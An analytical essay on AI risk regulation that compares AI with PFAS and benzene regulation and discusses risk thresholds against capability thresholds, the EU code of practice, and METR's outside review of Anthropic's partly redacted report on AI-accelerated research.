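*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* draws lessons for AI from the history of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that persist in soil, water and blood. According to the essay, toxicologists at DuPont linked PFAS to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

The essay recommends separating risk assessment from risk management for AI as well, so that companies and governments have to say openly how much risk they are accepting on other people's behalf. It argues that outsiders often can't tell how much a developer's choice of test determined the conclusion that a model was fit for release. It expects a fight over measurement, possibly lasting decades, because whoever sets the default assumptions can determine the conclusions. It also warns against using gaps in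 measurement as a reason to ignore harms already visible, such as discriminatory hiring software.

Better measurement may not help with that last problem. The essay cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who saw risk assessment as "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" and feared that increasingly detailed calculations would become a permanent excuse for delay.

The history of benzene regulation supports Nader. OSHA chose a limit of 1 part per million in 1978, had to produce numbers to justify it, and arrived at the same limit nine years later. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above that limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. But without an estimate, nobody would have known whether the limit would save one worker or a thousand, and OSHA would have had no way to decide whether to regulate benzene or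 one of hundreds of other chemicals first.

Defaults partly answer Nader, because they let an agency act before the evidence is complete. A cautious default, such as assuming that risk rises in a straight line with dose until someone proves otherwise, also gives manufacturers a reason to pay for better studies. If regulators instead assume no harm until someone proves it, manufacturers gain from delay, so they have a reason to ask for more research and delay finishing it.

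### Limits on probability and limits on capability

AI developers have mostly avoided stating an acceptable probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies had set capability thresholds but no limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper calls such limits *risk thresholds* and lists examples from other industries.

| Activity | Level of risk |
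|---|---|
| US aircraft: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances: an accident that kills 1,000 people | Acceptable at 1 in a million a year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: an accident that kills 1,000 people | Acceptable at 1 in 100 billion a year |

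The last two differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths, so AI regulators would have no standard figure to copy.

A risk threshold applies to cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so a developer can see whether it is being far stricter about one than the other. Setting the threshold in advance also prevents the developer from seeing an estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable. But a fixed threshold gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

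In a hypothetical example, a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The permitted increase in each attacker's chance of success then depends on how many people attempt such an attack each year.

| Attempts per year | Largest permitted increase in the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
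| 1,000 | 1 in a million |

If one company assumed 10 attempts and another assumed 1,000, the first could release a model that helps each attacker 100 times as much. Neither governments nor companies can fill in the table alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have intelligence about who might attack, while companies know what their models can do and how people use them.

No trial could check the middle row directly either. Even if 300,000 volunteers tried a stand-in task with the model's help and all of them failed, the true success rate could be as high as 1 in 100,000. Developers would have to estimate such a probability from a test result with a risk model, a causal chain with a number attached to each step. The difficulty of checking the probability is the best argument for stating the final rule as a capability, which testers can at least observe.

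An AI regulator would also have to decide whether a limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry. If 20 models each added a risk of 1 in 1,000, together they would add about 2%. US rocket regulators made a similar choice when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three.

Raman and colleagues observe that capability thresholds contain an unstated tolerance for risk. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds now, and think governments should decide how severe a harm society will accept. For models that people can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. This caution is reasonable, but "halfway" has no fixed meaning on a scale without a true zero.

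They also describe a choice that works like a toxicologist's default. A developer can require either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval to be below the threshold. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the estimate for the core tasks was 0.79 and the upper end was 2.62. With a threshold of 2, the models would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Raman and colleagues would treat the interval's overlap with the threshold as a reason to run a larger trial.

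### What the European code requires

The European Union has gone further than most in asking for risk estimates. Its code of practice is voluntary (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*), and companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

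Under the code's provisions on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs has to do the following for each such risk:

- describe scenarios in which the harm could happen, and model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art;
- estimate the probability and the severity of the harm;
- define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities, to which it may add estimates of risk;
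- include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail;
- justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and not proceed if it isn't.

This resembles a toxicologist's assessment more closely than anything in the companies' own early policies. The code also calls for companies to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. But the estimate does not have to be a number. The code's examples of adequate results include "moderate" and a table entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. One company could mean 1 in 100 by "unlikely" and another 1 in 100,000.

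The code does not specify an acceptable probability. Each company writes its own criteria and defends them to the EU's AI Office, which receives the company's safety framework unredacted within five business days of its confirmation. So the company chooses the assumptions, makes the estimate and proposes the acceptable level of risk, and the AI Office has to find any fault in the reasoning. California's SB 53 doesn't specify a probability either. It defines the size of a catastrophe precisely, but covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of one, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the Supreme Court's "significant".

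### Evidence that only the developer has

An outsider who doubts an IRIS value can usually look up the studies and recalculate it with a different dose-response curve. In one exception, ProPublica reported that IRIS scientists completed an assessment of a PFAS chemical in April 2025 but EPA had refused to publish it. For AI, the most informative evidence is often inside the company that developed the model.

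In its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic treats doubled progress as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

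METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question, with about 15 interviews and access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the AI benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. The threshold is 2, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the choice of analysis, just as whether a chemical is judged safe depends on the choice of curve.

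Readers can't easily judge which analysis is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since faster competitors could increase the risk under discussion. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its secrets, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

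Outside review still made a difference. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published that review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

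METR was there by agreement, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from what it published. Pesticide manufacturers, by contrast, must give EPA's pesticide office the studies that its regulations require. An AI regulator with similar powers could receive the data in confidence, repeat the calculation under several sets of assumptions and publish the range of results without disclosing the confidential data.
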